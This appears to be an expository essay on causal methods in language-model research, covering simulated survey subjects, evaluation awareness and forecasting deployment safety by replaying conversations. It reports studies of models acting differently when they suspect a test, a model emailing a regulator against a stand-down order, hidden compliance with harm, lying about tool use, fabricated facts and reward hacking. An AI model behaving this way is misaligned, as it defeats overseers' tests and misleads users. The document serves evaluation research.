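Researchers can check whether a treatment has changed the simulated person by asking about something the treatment could not have affected, which epidemiologists call a negative control outcome. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave models personas that specified only age and sex. In one experiment, the simulated person read one of two leading statements before a political survey question. In others, the simulated person talked with a chatbot that praised or criticized a book or film. The researchers then asked about traits such as race and citizenship.

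Let A be the treatment, Y the answer of interest, and X the person's unstated traits. In a randomized trial, the average answer under treatment a is

Σₓ P(x) · E[Y | A = a, X = x].

In a simulation, P(x) becomes P(x | a), because the model may imagine a different kind of person under each treatment. To measure this, Victoria Lin and colleagues compare the control answers Z under the two treatments:

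TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(z | A = 1) − P(z | A = 0)|.

If 40% of simulated people called themselves Republicans after one statement and 60% after the other, and the rest called themselves Democrats, the total variation distance (TVD) would be 0.2. Chance alone makes the TVD slightly positive in small samples.

Most models showed substantial differences. Some of the controls are weaker than others, because a leading statement could change a real person's answers to other political questions but not their race.

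To reduce the differences, they asked simulated people in both groups for more details, picked one answer at random for each persona, and used it under both treatments. In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the TVD for several models. Adding religion and questions closely related to the topic then lowered it. The estimated treatment effects also changed over the first few rounds, then settled. This suggests that the simulated groups had become more alike. The study didn't test whether their answers matched those of real people.

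### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia instead prefer to describe the experiment in the prompt. Human experiments usually keep subjects blind to the design so that they don't adjust their answers to suit the researcher. In the "unblinded" prompt, Gui and Toubia explain that the price is drawn at random between a stated minimum and maximum, and that the customer sees one price and doesn't know about the draw. Because the price is random, a high one is not evidence that the store is expensive.

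This reduced the average error by between 1% and more than 60% for every model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. They also trained GPT-4o mini further on the human answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. In some versions they added 10,000 Amazon purchases, which include no cases where a shopper decided not to buy. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

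| Further training | Design not in test prompt | Design in test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Survey, without the design | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Survey, with the design | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| Survey and Amazon, without the design | 23.3 | 12.6 |
| Survey and Amazon, with the design | 14.5 | 12.0 |

Without further training or a description of the design, the model did worse than always guessing a purchase rate of 50%, which can never be off by more than 50 points. Describing the design removed a quarter of the error, but training on real answers removed far more. The description helped most when the irrelevant Amazon data had made the model worse, and adding the description only at test time reversed nearly all of that decline.

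The unblinded prompt changes several things at once. It reveals that the price was drawn at random, changes the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customer behavior, and gives away the regular price, which is the exact midpoint of the stated range. So we can't attribute the whole improvement to revealing that the price was random.

Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, provide a somewhat cleaner test. They repeated the pricing study with GPT-4o and a prompt closely following the original, and again got an inverted U. The model's written reasoning showed that simulated shoppers took a price of zero for a mistake and declined to buy. The researchers then added a short introduction about the study and its range of prices. The shoppers now accepted that a price of zero meant the product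 was free, and purchases fell steadily from almost 100% at the lowest prices to about 40% at the highest. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also reproduced the human pattern only with the introduction.

A more complicated experiment used a crowdfunding game in which inventors could signal that their project was good by promising refunds if it failed to get funded. People funded good projects more often when inventors chose whether to offer refunds than when chance decided. GPT-4o produced the opposite result even when the prompt described the design. It matched the human result only when the prompt also told it to update its beliefs with Bayes' rule and compare expected payoffs. The match is less impressive because that instruction supplies part of the reasoning the experiment is meant to study.

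The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2027) warns in *From Prompts to Constructs* that telling a model about an experiment may also change the psychological process it simulates. Researchers keep human subjects blind partly for the same reason.

### Ambiguous prompts and weak models

Gui and Toubia argue that the fault lies in the prompts and that better models alone cannot fix it. Take two questions:

- q₁: Would customers buy the product if someone set its price at $6?
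- q₂: Do customers buy the product where its price happens to be $6?

In the invented example, the answers are 90 and 98. Let s(q) be the prompt a researcher writes for question q. A way of writing prompts is ambiguous if two questions with different correct answers lead to the same prompt, s(q₁) = s(q₂) = p. A model f responds only to the prompt, so if f(p) is the right answer to q₁, it is the wrong answer to q₂, however capable the model is.

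Adding details can make this worse. Suppose a prompt mentions a price, a soda tax, a drink's sugar content and an article about sugar that the customer has read. The researcher might be asking about the effect of the price, the article or the stated sugar content, and nothing in the prompt shows which.

The proof correctly shows that no model can answer both questions from the same words, but it doesn't show that a model must choose the wrong one. A model that always assumed q₁ would give the right answer to everyone who simulates experiments. Gui and Toubia expect models to tend to assume q₂ because most of the models' training text describes a world in which nobody set prices at random.

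Evidence on whether stronger models do better is mixed. In the pricing study, GPT-5 needed the introduction just as GPT-4o did. In Victoria Lin and colleagues' film experiment, the two smallest and oldest models changed the simulated person least, perhaps because they are worse at inferring unstated context. But in the survey experiment, one of these two models changed the person most.

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the results depend on the model. Alexander and Kling asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at a given annual tax, and tried ten taxes from $20 to $3,000. With a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended "yes" in all 600 runs for local and distant watersheds, even at $3,000. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra recommended "yes" less often as the tax rose,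 ending at 0% and 8%. All six models had the same prompts, so ambiguity alone cannot explain the difference. The older models may have favored "yes" regardless of the tax, which Alexander and Kling plan to check by swapping the order of the options.

A curve can slope down and still be far from the human one. Sonnet 5 would have the household pay about four times the averages from a survey of real households, and Terra about six times. Alexander and Kling also note that models may have learned the expected results from the research behind such tests.

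### Human subjects also fill in details

Horton and colleagues reply that people do the same thing. In one of their simulations, an employer hires one of two dishwashers. One has a year's experience and asks for between $12 and $17 an hour, while the other has none and asks for $13. A minimum wage of $15 raises any lower request to that amount. Across 43 models, the minimum wage increased the hired worker's pay by an average of $1.31 an hour. When the prompt added that the typical wage was $12, the average increase was $1.98, and the effect on the hired worker's experience grew from about one month to about three.

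Horton and colleagues accept that, without this information, the models may guess the typical wage from the applicants' requests, but they think a human manager would probably guess too. They see this as a problem of external validity (whether a result carries over to other settings), not a flaw in the experiment itself.

Survey researchers have seen human subjects do this. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, report that calling a hypothetical country "a democracy" changes people's beliefs about where it is. Answers to a survey about how democracy affects support for a war may therefore partly reflect the imagined location.

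Horton and colleagues are right that, with randomization, the new price in the prompt causes the change in the model's answers. But that effect includes everything the model infers from the new price, and a store wants to know the effect of raising its price while its competitors' prices stay the same. People in the pricing study answered a similarly short question and still produced a downward-sloping demand curve. One likely reason is that they already knew roughly what Coca-Cola costs, whereas nobody has prior knowledge of a hypothetical country. The comparison with human subjects is therefore most convincing for unfamiliar scenarios.

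Sometimes the researcher changes the second variable without any help from the model. Zhicheng Lin describes a 2025 study by Li and Qi that questioned simulated Chinese subjects in Chinese and simulated Americans in English. Any difference between the groups could come from the stated identity or from the language of the prompt. Lin's solution is to cross the two, so that each identity answers in each language. Here are invented scores on a scale of attachment to family:

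| Stated identity | Prompt in English | Prompt in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| American | 40 | 55 |
| Chinese | 45 | 60 |

Comparing only Americans in English with Chinese subjects in Chinese gives a difference of 20 points. The full table shows that 15 of those points come from the language and 5 from the identity. If the gap between identities were 5 points in English and 15 in Chinese, identity would have no single effect, and the researcher would have to report a separate effect for each language.

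## A language model led to believe it is not being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. In a safety test, an exam-style question or an office scenario where sabotage is oddly easy can prompt this recognition. If the recognition changes what the model does, its good behavior in the test is weak evidence that it will behave well in ordinary use.

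Evaluators therefore ask whether the model would act the same if it took the situation for real use. They have tried several ways to change what the model believes:

- tell the model that it is deployed, meaning in ordinary use
- tell the model that it is not being evaluated
- add or delete sentences about testing in the reasoning the model writes before it answers
- steer the model, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output
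- make the scenario more realistic.

Like surgeons in a trial, these versions are interchangeable only if they lead to the same outcome.

### "Deployed" and "not being evaluated"

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) found in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that the first two instructions can have very different effects, although they sound equivalent. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-27B to mark its answer with a section sign (§) whenever it takes a prompt for a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They trained it first on invented documents about a fictional family of models with this habit, then on edited examples of the desired behavior.

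They then counted how often the marker appeared under different instructions. The table shows the results for exam questions (MMLU), harmful requests (HarmBench) and messages that real users sent to a chatbot (WildChat).

| Added instruction | MMLU | HarmBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| Model belongs to the fictional family | 99.7% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Same, and it is undergoing evaluation | 99.9% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
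| Same, and it is deployed for a business customer | 98.3% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| Same, and it is not being evaluated | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

On the exam questions, the sentence about deployment had almost no effect, while the sentence denying an evaluation removed the marker almost completely. Donnelly and colleagues explain that a deployed model can still be tested. A business customer might well test a model with exam questions, so the sentence about deployment does not contradict the evidence from the question itself.

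The drop to 0.1% may overstate how much the model's assessment changed. Training had tied the marker to being evaluated, so "not being evaluated" could act as an instruction to omit it, whatever the question looks like. Accuracy on MMLU, scored with the markers deleted, also changed little. It was 88.4% with only the family named, 88.1% with the sentence about deployment and 88.5% with the denial. But a model has little reason to answer exam questions differently in real use, so these scores don't show how it would respond to a harmful request.

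Even the real conversations in the WildChat column set off the marker in 14.8% of cases when the instruction named the fictional family. Before the special training, Qwen's reasoning suggested that the user was evaluating it in 9.5% of a sample of these conversations. Some of the users may have been testing the chatbot. Denying an evaluation brings the marker down to 0.2%, far below its rate in the real conversations. Ordinary use produces some suspicion, so an evaluator who wants to predict ordinary behavior should aim for the same amount.

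The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentions being tested in safety evaluations with how often it does so in deployment traffic. The rates were similar except in an evaluation of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Beam's developer adds that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. Replaying real conversations to a new model avoids some of the difficulty, because the prompts come from deployment.

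### Ordinary tasks and suspicious ones

A scenario can look like a test because of its task or because of its environment, such as an unconvincing user or fake output from a software tool. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated these two causes. They used records of staff working with the coding assistant Claude Code at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They summarized the tasks in those records and reran them in a simulated environment, where another language model played the user and produced the tools' output. In the same environment, they also ran invented tasks that gave the model a chance to sabotage AI safety research.

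This gave them three kinds of transcript:

| | Ordinary task | Sabotage opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Real environment | Staff records | None |
| Simulated environment | Reruns of the same tasks | Invented scenarios |

The tested models saw pairs of transcripts and picked the one more likely to come from an evaluation. On ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance at telling the simulation from the real records, and the best was right 62% of the time. But every model judged the sabotage scenarios more test-like than the real records, often explaining that those situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

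So a realistic environment did not make a suspicious task look ordinary. The abstract of *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly attributes awareness to the plausibility of the task rather than the realism of the scenario.

Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable, and that it does no harm if the same tasks would cause the same suspicion in deployment. This is a good argument for a test meant to predict behavior in rare, high-stakes situations, but it is less useful for learning how the model would act if it were sure the situation was real.

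The comparison on ordinary tasks is flawed because all the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated transcripts it had produced itself. For the other models, the real and simulated transcripts therefore differed in author as well as environment. The 62% figure is for a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, which might have picked up on the difference in authorship.

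Making a scenario more realistic can also change the task. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) builds on automated audits, in which an auditor model plays everyone and everything the tested model interacts with. Before each move, the auditor drafted several options, a copy of the tested model criticized them, and the auditor revised them. The copy then chose the option most like real use.

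They measured realism by showing the tested model an audit and a real conversation and asking which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit 26% of the time, up from 10%, and GPT-5.5 picked it 6% of the time, up from 1%. A model that could not tell audits from real conversations would pick the audit about 50% of the time.

In the more realistic audits, concerning behavior increased in Sonnet 4.6 and decreased in GPT-5.5. Different temptations could explain both changes without any change in the models' awareness of being tested, because the new audits were also longer and subtler and kept less closely to their assigned topics. Ahlqvist and colleagues trace much of GPT-5.5's earlier misbehavior to drastic acts that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, when it had found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had no human to contact. That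 situation never arose in the realistic audits. Sonnet had refused openly harmful requests in the old audits, but it went along with harm hidden inside routine work in the new ones.

Ahlqvist and colleagues' other technique, a cleaner intervention, was to place the tested model inside the software that real coding agents use, so that its instructions and tool descriptions matched those in deployment. In coding audits, this raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21%.

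### Writing style and question format

Even small features of a prompt, such as its writing style, can suggest to a model that it is being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs, one in the style of an AI researcher and one in the style of an ordinary user. They attached the paragraphs to programming questions and asked several models whether they were in an evaluation or talking to a real user. The researcher's style raised the probability of "evaluation" by 13% to 27%. Even when the instructions said that the models were deployed, they answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time.

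The researcher's style combined technical vocabulary, long sentences, references to earlier work, more detail and citation marks. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. Style is also evidence about who the writer is, and AI researchers use deployed models too. Baek and colleagues suspect that some apparent misbehavior comes from models trying to give researchers interesting results, rather than from models hiding their aims. If so, rewriting a prompt in plainer language could change a model's behavior by changing who it seems to be answering, even if the model thought it was just as likely to be in a test.

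Question format causes a similar problem. Tests often consist of multiple-choice questions, while users write casually, so a method that seems to detect evaluation awareness may only detect the multiple-choice format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that this is largely true of standard probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations.

To separate format from context, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used prompts that combined each format, benchmark or casual, with each context, test or deployment. They measured how well models themselves told the contexts apart using AUROC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508 on these prompts. In benchmark format, it recognized almost every test but also mistook nearly all deployment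 prompts for tests.

### Whether awareness changes behavior

Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether evaluation awareness matters. In their papers' titles, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff say it "has limited effect on behaviour", while Aranguri and Bloom say that awareness expressed in reasoning "inflates measured safety", and Deckenbach and colleagues say that models that know how evaluations are designed "score safer".

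Donnelly and colleagues summarize all three, and the summaries show that the studies concern different conditions:

| Study | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knecht and colleagues | Sentences about testing, added to or removed from the reasoning | At most small effects on answers |
| Aranguri and Bloom | Awareness expressed in the reasoning | Often goes with safer behavior |
| Deckenbach and colleagues | Knowledge of evaluations acquired in training | May make models safer, even if they never mention a test |

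All three findings could be true. Deleting "this may be a test" from a model's reasoning leaves the prompt that led to the thought, so the model may still recognize the test. A small effect then shows that the sentence matters little, but awareness may still matter. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute that illustrates the difference between recognizing a test and mentioning it. When asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being evaluated without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

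A correlation between stated awareness of a test and safe behavior doesn't show that the awareness caused the behavior. For example, a crude request for bomb-making instructions may both look like a test and be easy to refuse. Across many requests, a model would then refuse more often when it mentioned a test, even if recognizing the test did not affect its decision.

Teaching a model about evaluations produces a new model, so comparing it with the old one uses a retrained-model counterfactual. The training could make the model safer by teaching it to recognize tests or by teaching it what evaluators consider harmful.

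An edit that hardly changes a model's answers to questions may still affect whether it hides something from its user. Donnelly and colleagues report that Schoen and colleagues also added and removed reasoning about evaluation, and found a change in how often models took covert actions.

Other studies change the prompt instead of the reasoning. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, first unchanged and then with different framings. Another language model judged whether each answer complied.

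| Framing | Average compliance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% | |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% | −5.8 points |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% | −4.8 points |

Both framings lowered compliance by about the same amount. If they had only moved the model's belief toward "real" or toward "test", we would expect them to move compliance in opposite directions. But telling a model that the situation is real also implies that any harm would be real, and mentioning a grader may remind it of the standards it should meet. An evaluator who compared only the two framings would find a difference of one point and might conclude that models ignore whether they are in a test. If the evaluator instead compared only the original request with the grader framing, they would conclude that awareness of being tested makes models safer.

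The effects also depended on the scoring method. They almost vanished when Nayan and colleagues looked for key words instead of using a judge model, with the three rates at 17.9%, 17.3% and 17.4%. They also told an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that tasks were hypothetical instead of real. Clear refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%, but compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the former refusals became ambiguous answers. Telling a model that a task is hypothetical is another change that is easily confused with telling it that it is being tested, but a test can use a real question and a user can ask a hypothetical one.

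A model that believes it is being tested may have different kinds of test in mind. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examines the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, which complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its limits. If removing the first belief lowered compliance and removing the second raised it, an experiment that removed both could find an average effect near zero. That might explain some of the small effects in this literature, but the gap is a correlation and doesn't show that either belief affected compliance.

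The size of the effect also varies between models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study that found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only 5 of 25 models. In a draft report on about 32,000 runs, Jonnalagadda (2026) found that prompt framing predicted changes in refusals more reliably than awareness stated in the reasoning did. This fits Knecht and colleagues' result, since their edits did not change the prompt.

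### What a steering direction carries along

Steering might seem to avoid these difficulties because it acts on the model's internal state and leaves the words of the prompt unchanged. But researchers still need words to find the direction. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of short prompts from earlier work. One pair consists of "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". If a(x) is the list of activations at the last token of prompt x, the direction is the average difference

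v = (1/16) Σ [a(deployment prompt) − a(evaluation prompt)].

The researchers rescale v and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. A positive multiple pushes the model toward "deployment" and a negative one toward "evaluation".

The vector v also includes any other consistent difference between the two sides of the pairs. One of the 16 pairs contrasts "a real scenario" with "a fake scenario", and others contrast a human with an assessment system. Suppose that activations represent two things, whether the model is in a test and whether the situation is fictional, and that every evaluation prompt suggests both. The direction toward "evaluation" is then (1, 1). Suppose also that recognizing a test lowers the log-odds of complying with a harmful request by 1, while believing the situation is fictional raises them by 3. Steering toward "evaluation" then raises the log-odds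 by 2, although recognizing the test alone would lower them by 1.

A similar reversal has appeared in real experiments. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B and found that it complied with harmful requests more often when pushed toward "evaluation" and less often when pushed toward "deployment", by up to 7.5 percentage points. Yet telling models about a grader had made them comply less on average. The two experiments covered different sets of models, so the contrast isn't conclusive, but it could arise if the steering direction also represented "fictional". Random directions of the same size had no such effect, but like a paraphrase, a random direction only shows how much the model reacts to any disturbance, not which of the features in a direction caused the reaction.

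The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a well-known result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that raises the same concern. Steering against a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. The model may have behaved better without steering because it suspected a test. But making a model less sensitive to suspicious content may also make it worse at noticing harmful requests, and it would then misbehave more even if it had never suspected a test.

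Researchers have also found the problem outside safety testing. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from logic questions. The researchers built a direction from a model's successes and failures at spotting contradictions. The model had answered "contradiction" in nearly every success and "entailment" in nearly every failure, so the direction mostly captured a preference for one label over the other.

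Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes can't separate them. More examples of the same kind don't help, so the remedy is to collect examples in which one changes without the other. For evaluation awareness, that would mean including fictional situations in deployment and real ones in tests.

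The choice of pairs also determines which instruction the steering resembles. Donnelly and colleagues built a direction from the same 16 pairs, none of which states that the model is not being evaluated. Steering toward deployment lowered the marker rate from 5.0% to 0.2% on HarmBench, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on MMLU. On exam questions, steering therefore had an effect much closer to that of telling the model it was deployed than to that of telling it that it was not being evaluated. The direction also predicted which WildChat messages would set off the marker no better than chance (AUROC 0.477). Adding it still changed the marker rate, so a direction can influence a behavior without being what normally controls it.

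The strength of the steering also matters. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, some combinations of strength and layer made Qwen3-32B return empty answers. Weaker steering toward "evaluation" made models mention tests more often. Steering toward "deployment" didn't consistently make them mention tests less often, because at least 93.9% of each model's answers had shown no sign of test awareness before steering, which left little room to detect a decrease.

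### Keeping the random draws the same

Side effects are hard to see because random word choice alone can make a steered run differ from an unsteered one. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, remove this source of variation by separating the model's scores from the random noise:

next word = the word w with the highest score(w) + noise(w).

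If the noise for each word comes from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, this procedure chooses words with exactly the model's usual probabilities. Researchers can then change the model while keeping the noise the same.

Suppose the next word is either "can", with a score of 1.0, or "cannot", with a score of 0.5. The model chooses "can" 62% of the time. Steering changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.7, and the model then chooses "can" 52% of the time. The table shows how often an unsteered run and a second run choose different words.

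| Noise in the second run | No steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 47% | 49% |
| Same as in the first run | 0% | 10% |

Steering seems to make almost no difference to how often individual runs disagree when the noise is fresh, but when the noise is the same, steering causes every disagreement.

The noise behind an existing text is usually unknown, but the text limits what it could have been. If the model wrote "can", the noise must have had a value that led the model to choose "can". Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise at random from the values consistent with the observed text, then generate the text again with the altered model. This is the same first step as inferring a loan applicant's unexplained savings from her salary and balance. In the example, if a text said "can", the probability that it would have said "cannot" under steering is about 16%.

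That figure depends on the assumption about the noise. If the procedure drew separate noise for the steered model, the word frequencies of both models would stay the same, but the probability would be 48%. We can't tell which figure is right from the two models' output, however much of it we collect. Ravfogel and colleagues chose Gumbel noise partly because it is simple and partly because researchers have long used this kind of model to study human choices.

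They tested several interventions on texts that should have been unrelated to them. The original model continued the first five words of 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences, and the altered model then generated its own version with the inferred noise. A surgical intervention would have left nearly all the texts unchanged. The most precise intervention tested edited GPT2-XL's parameters so that the model would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Even this edit typically changed 10% to 15% of an unrelated text, measured by the edits needed to turn one version into the other. Steering for honesty or gender changed more. Part of the difference builds up as the text goes on, because one changed word alters the context for every word after it.

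Ravfogel and colleagues also looked at 75 texts that did mention the Louvre and Paris. The edited model placed the museum in Rome in 54.6% of them and still placed it in Paris in the rest. The edit was meant to change only the museum's location, but in one text it also changed the founder and the date. The original model had written that Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308, and the edited model wrote that Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108.

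The same check would work for a direction meant to remove evaluation awareness. An evaluator could apply the direction to recipes or weather reports and keep the noise fixed. If many of those texts changed, the evaluator could not attribute a change in the model's behavior during a safety test to awareness alone.

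## A new model put in place of the deployed one

Before releasing a new model, a developer wants to know how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. One approach is to take real conversations people had with the current model and see how the new one would have replied. But a deployed model helps produce the inputs it receives.

Suppose a company replaces model Y with model X. After the first exchange, the conversation contains X's earlier replies instead of Y's, which changes what users write next. If X can search the web or run code, it gives different commands and gets different results. Over the following weeks, people learn what X does well and bring it different tasks. Testing X by having it reply to users' old conversations with Y misses most of these changes. The test measures the new model's direct effect on a reply, but the developer wants to know the total effect of releasing it.

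Here is an invented example of how the mix of requests can matter:

| Type of request | X's misbehavior per 100,000 replies | Share of requests under Y | Share of requests under X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 20 | 90% | 70% |
| Coding | 200 | 10% | 30% |

Replaying Y's conversations with X in Y's place gives a forecast of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 38 per 100,000. The real rate after release is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 200 = 74 per 100,000. The forecast is about half the real rate, although the replay measured X's behavior correctly for both types of request.

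### The isolation assumption

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) faced this problem with the ads on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A statistical model estimates how likely a user is to click each ad, and these estimates help determine which ads appear and where. Replacing the model changes the clicks on a page, and can also change whether users come back, how much advertisers bid, and what data the next model learns from.

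They solve this by asking how the system would have performed with a different scoring model "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They call this premise an isolation assumption, meaning that the outcome on one page doesn't affect any other page, and that users' intentions and the available ads come from the same distribution whichever model is running. Since this is only partly true, they want engineers to state the assumption and keep checking it. Revenue can rise while users and advertisers become less satisfied, so engineers should also track measures such as human judges' ratings of ad relevance.

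Bottou and colleagues also explain that replaying old data works only if engineers can compute every step between what they change and what they measure. With an image classifier, they can run the new classifier on old images and compare its answers with the correct labels. Replay doesn't work for ads, because nobody can compute whether a user would have clicked on an ad that never appeared.

Bottou and colleagues instead randomly scaled the minimum scores that ads needed for the most prominent positions on 22 million search pages. They then estimated what would happen if the minimums were 18% lower by giving more weight to the pages that were more typical of that change. They also lowered the minimums by about 18% on a separate slice of traffic, and the results closely matched the estimates.

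This check did not test the isolation assumption, because Bottou and colleagues assigned individual pages to the slices without regard to who was viewing them. A regular user would have seen a mixture of pages from different slices, so the comparison could not show how users would react to months of seeing only changed pages.

Reweighting is impractical for a chatbot, because the old model would almost never have written the new model's exact reply. But replaying works for a single reply without tools, since the developer can run the new model on the old conversation and grade what it writes. Replaying is no longer exact when the result also depends on something the developer can't compute, such as what a live website would return or what the user would write next.

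### Replaying conversations with the next model

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a method of this kind in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the deployed model Y. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest. What remains is the conversation prefix.
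2. Have the new model X write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehavior, then count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with X and compare the rates.

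X → Y denotes a simulation in which model X replies to prefixes from model Y's deployment. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 replies in conversations that people had with GPT-5.2. The method uses r(X → Y), the rate of some misbehavior in the simulation, to estimate r(X), the rate of that misbehavior once X is in use.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. A GPT-5 model graded each final reply. The grading for GPT-5.4 covered 20 categories. Eleven were for disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and the other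 nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done.

### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The tests cover nine categories of disallowed content, so three changes of model (GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and so on) gave 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

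| | Simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direction correct, 13 large changes | 12 | 7 |
| Direction correct, all 27 changes | 20 | 16 |

Three of the baseline's six misses on large changes concerned extremism. Every model had a failure rate of zero on the baseline's extremism prompts, so the baseline predicted no change each time. Without that category, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the baseline in 7 of 10. A difference of two cases is much weaker evidence, but the simulation does have a real advantage in being able to detect changes where a fixed set of difficult prompts no longer causes failures.

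The direction forecasts compare the old model's simulated rate with the new model's, which helps when the simulation has the same bias for both. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0, so the forecast direction was right even though both simulated rates were too low.

### Predicting the rates themselves

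The rate forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, this would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, so forecasting no change in rates could also produce a high correlation.

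Williams and colleagues therefore set a harder test, for which they preregistered a prediction and a method of analysis. They predicted that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The results did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly less accurate on average.

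The score for a forecast p, when the observed share is q, is

loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)].

Misses on common behaviors usually cost the most under this rule. Here are the rates per 100,000 replies for four categories:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
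| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. But the simulation's error on fabricated facts, where the rate changed little, cancelled the whole gain in the average score.

OpenAI registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, about six weeks after release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The second set did better than an assumption of no change (p = 0.20), but partly because someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made that assumption look worse than it was. Correcting the error removed the advantage. The simulation also beat rate estimates derived from Challenging Prompts (p =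 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation because they had corrected those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

They point out that the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but this comparison favors the simulation because the no-change forecast is, by definition, off by at least that much in all 11 categories. The developer also can't know in advance which categories those will be.

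### Old conversations or an unfaithful environment

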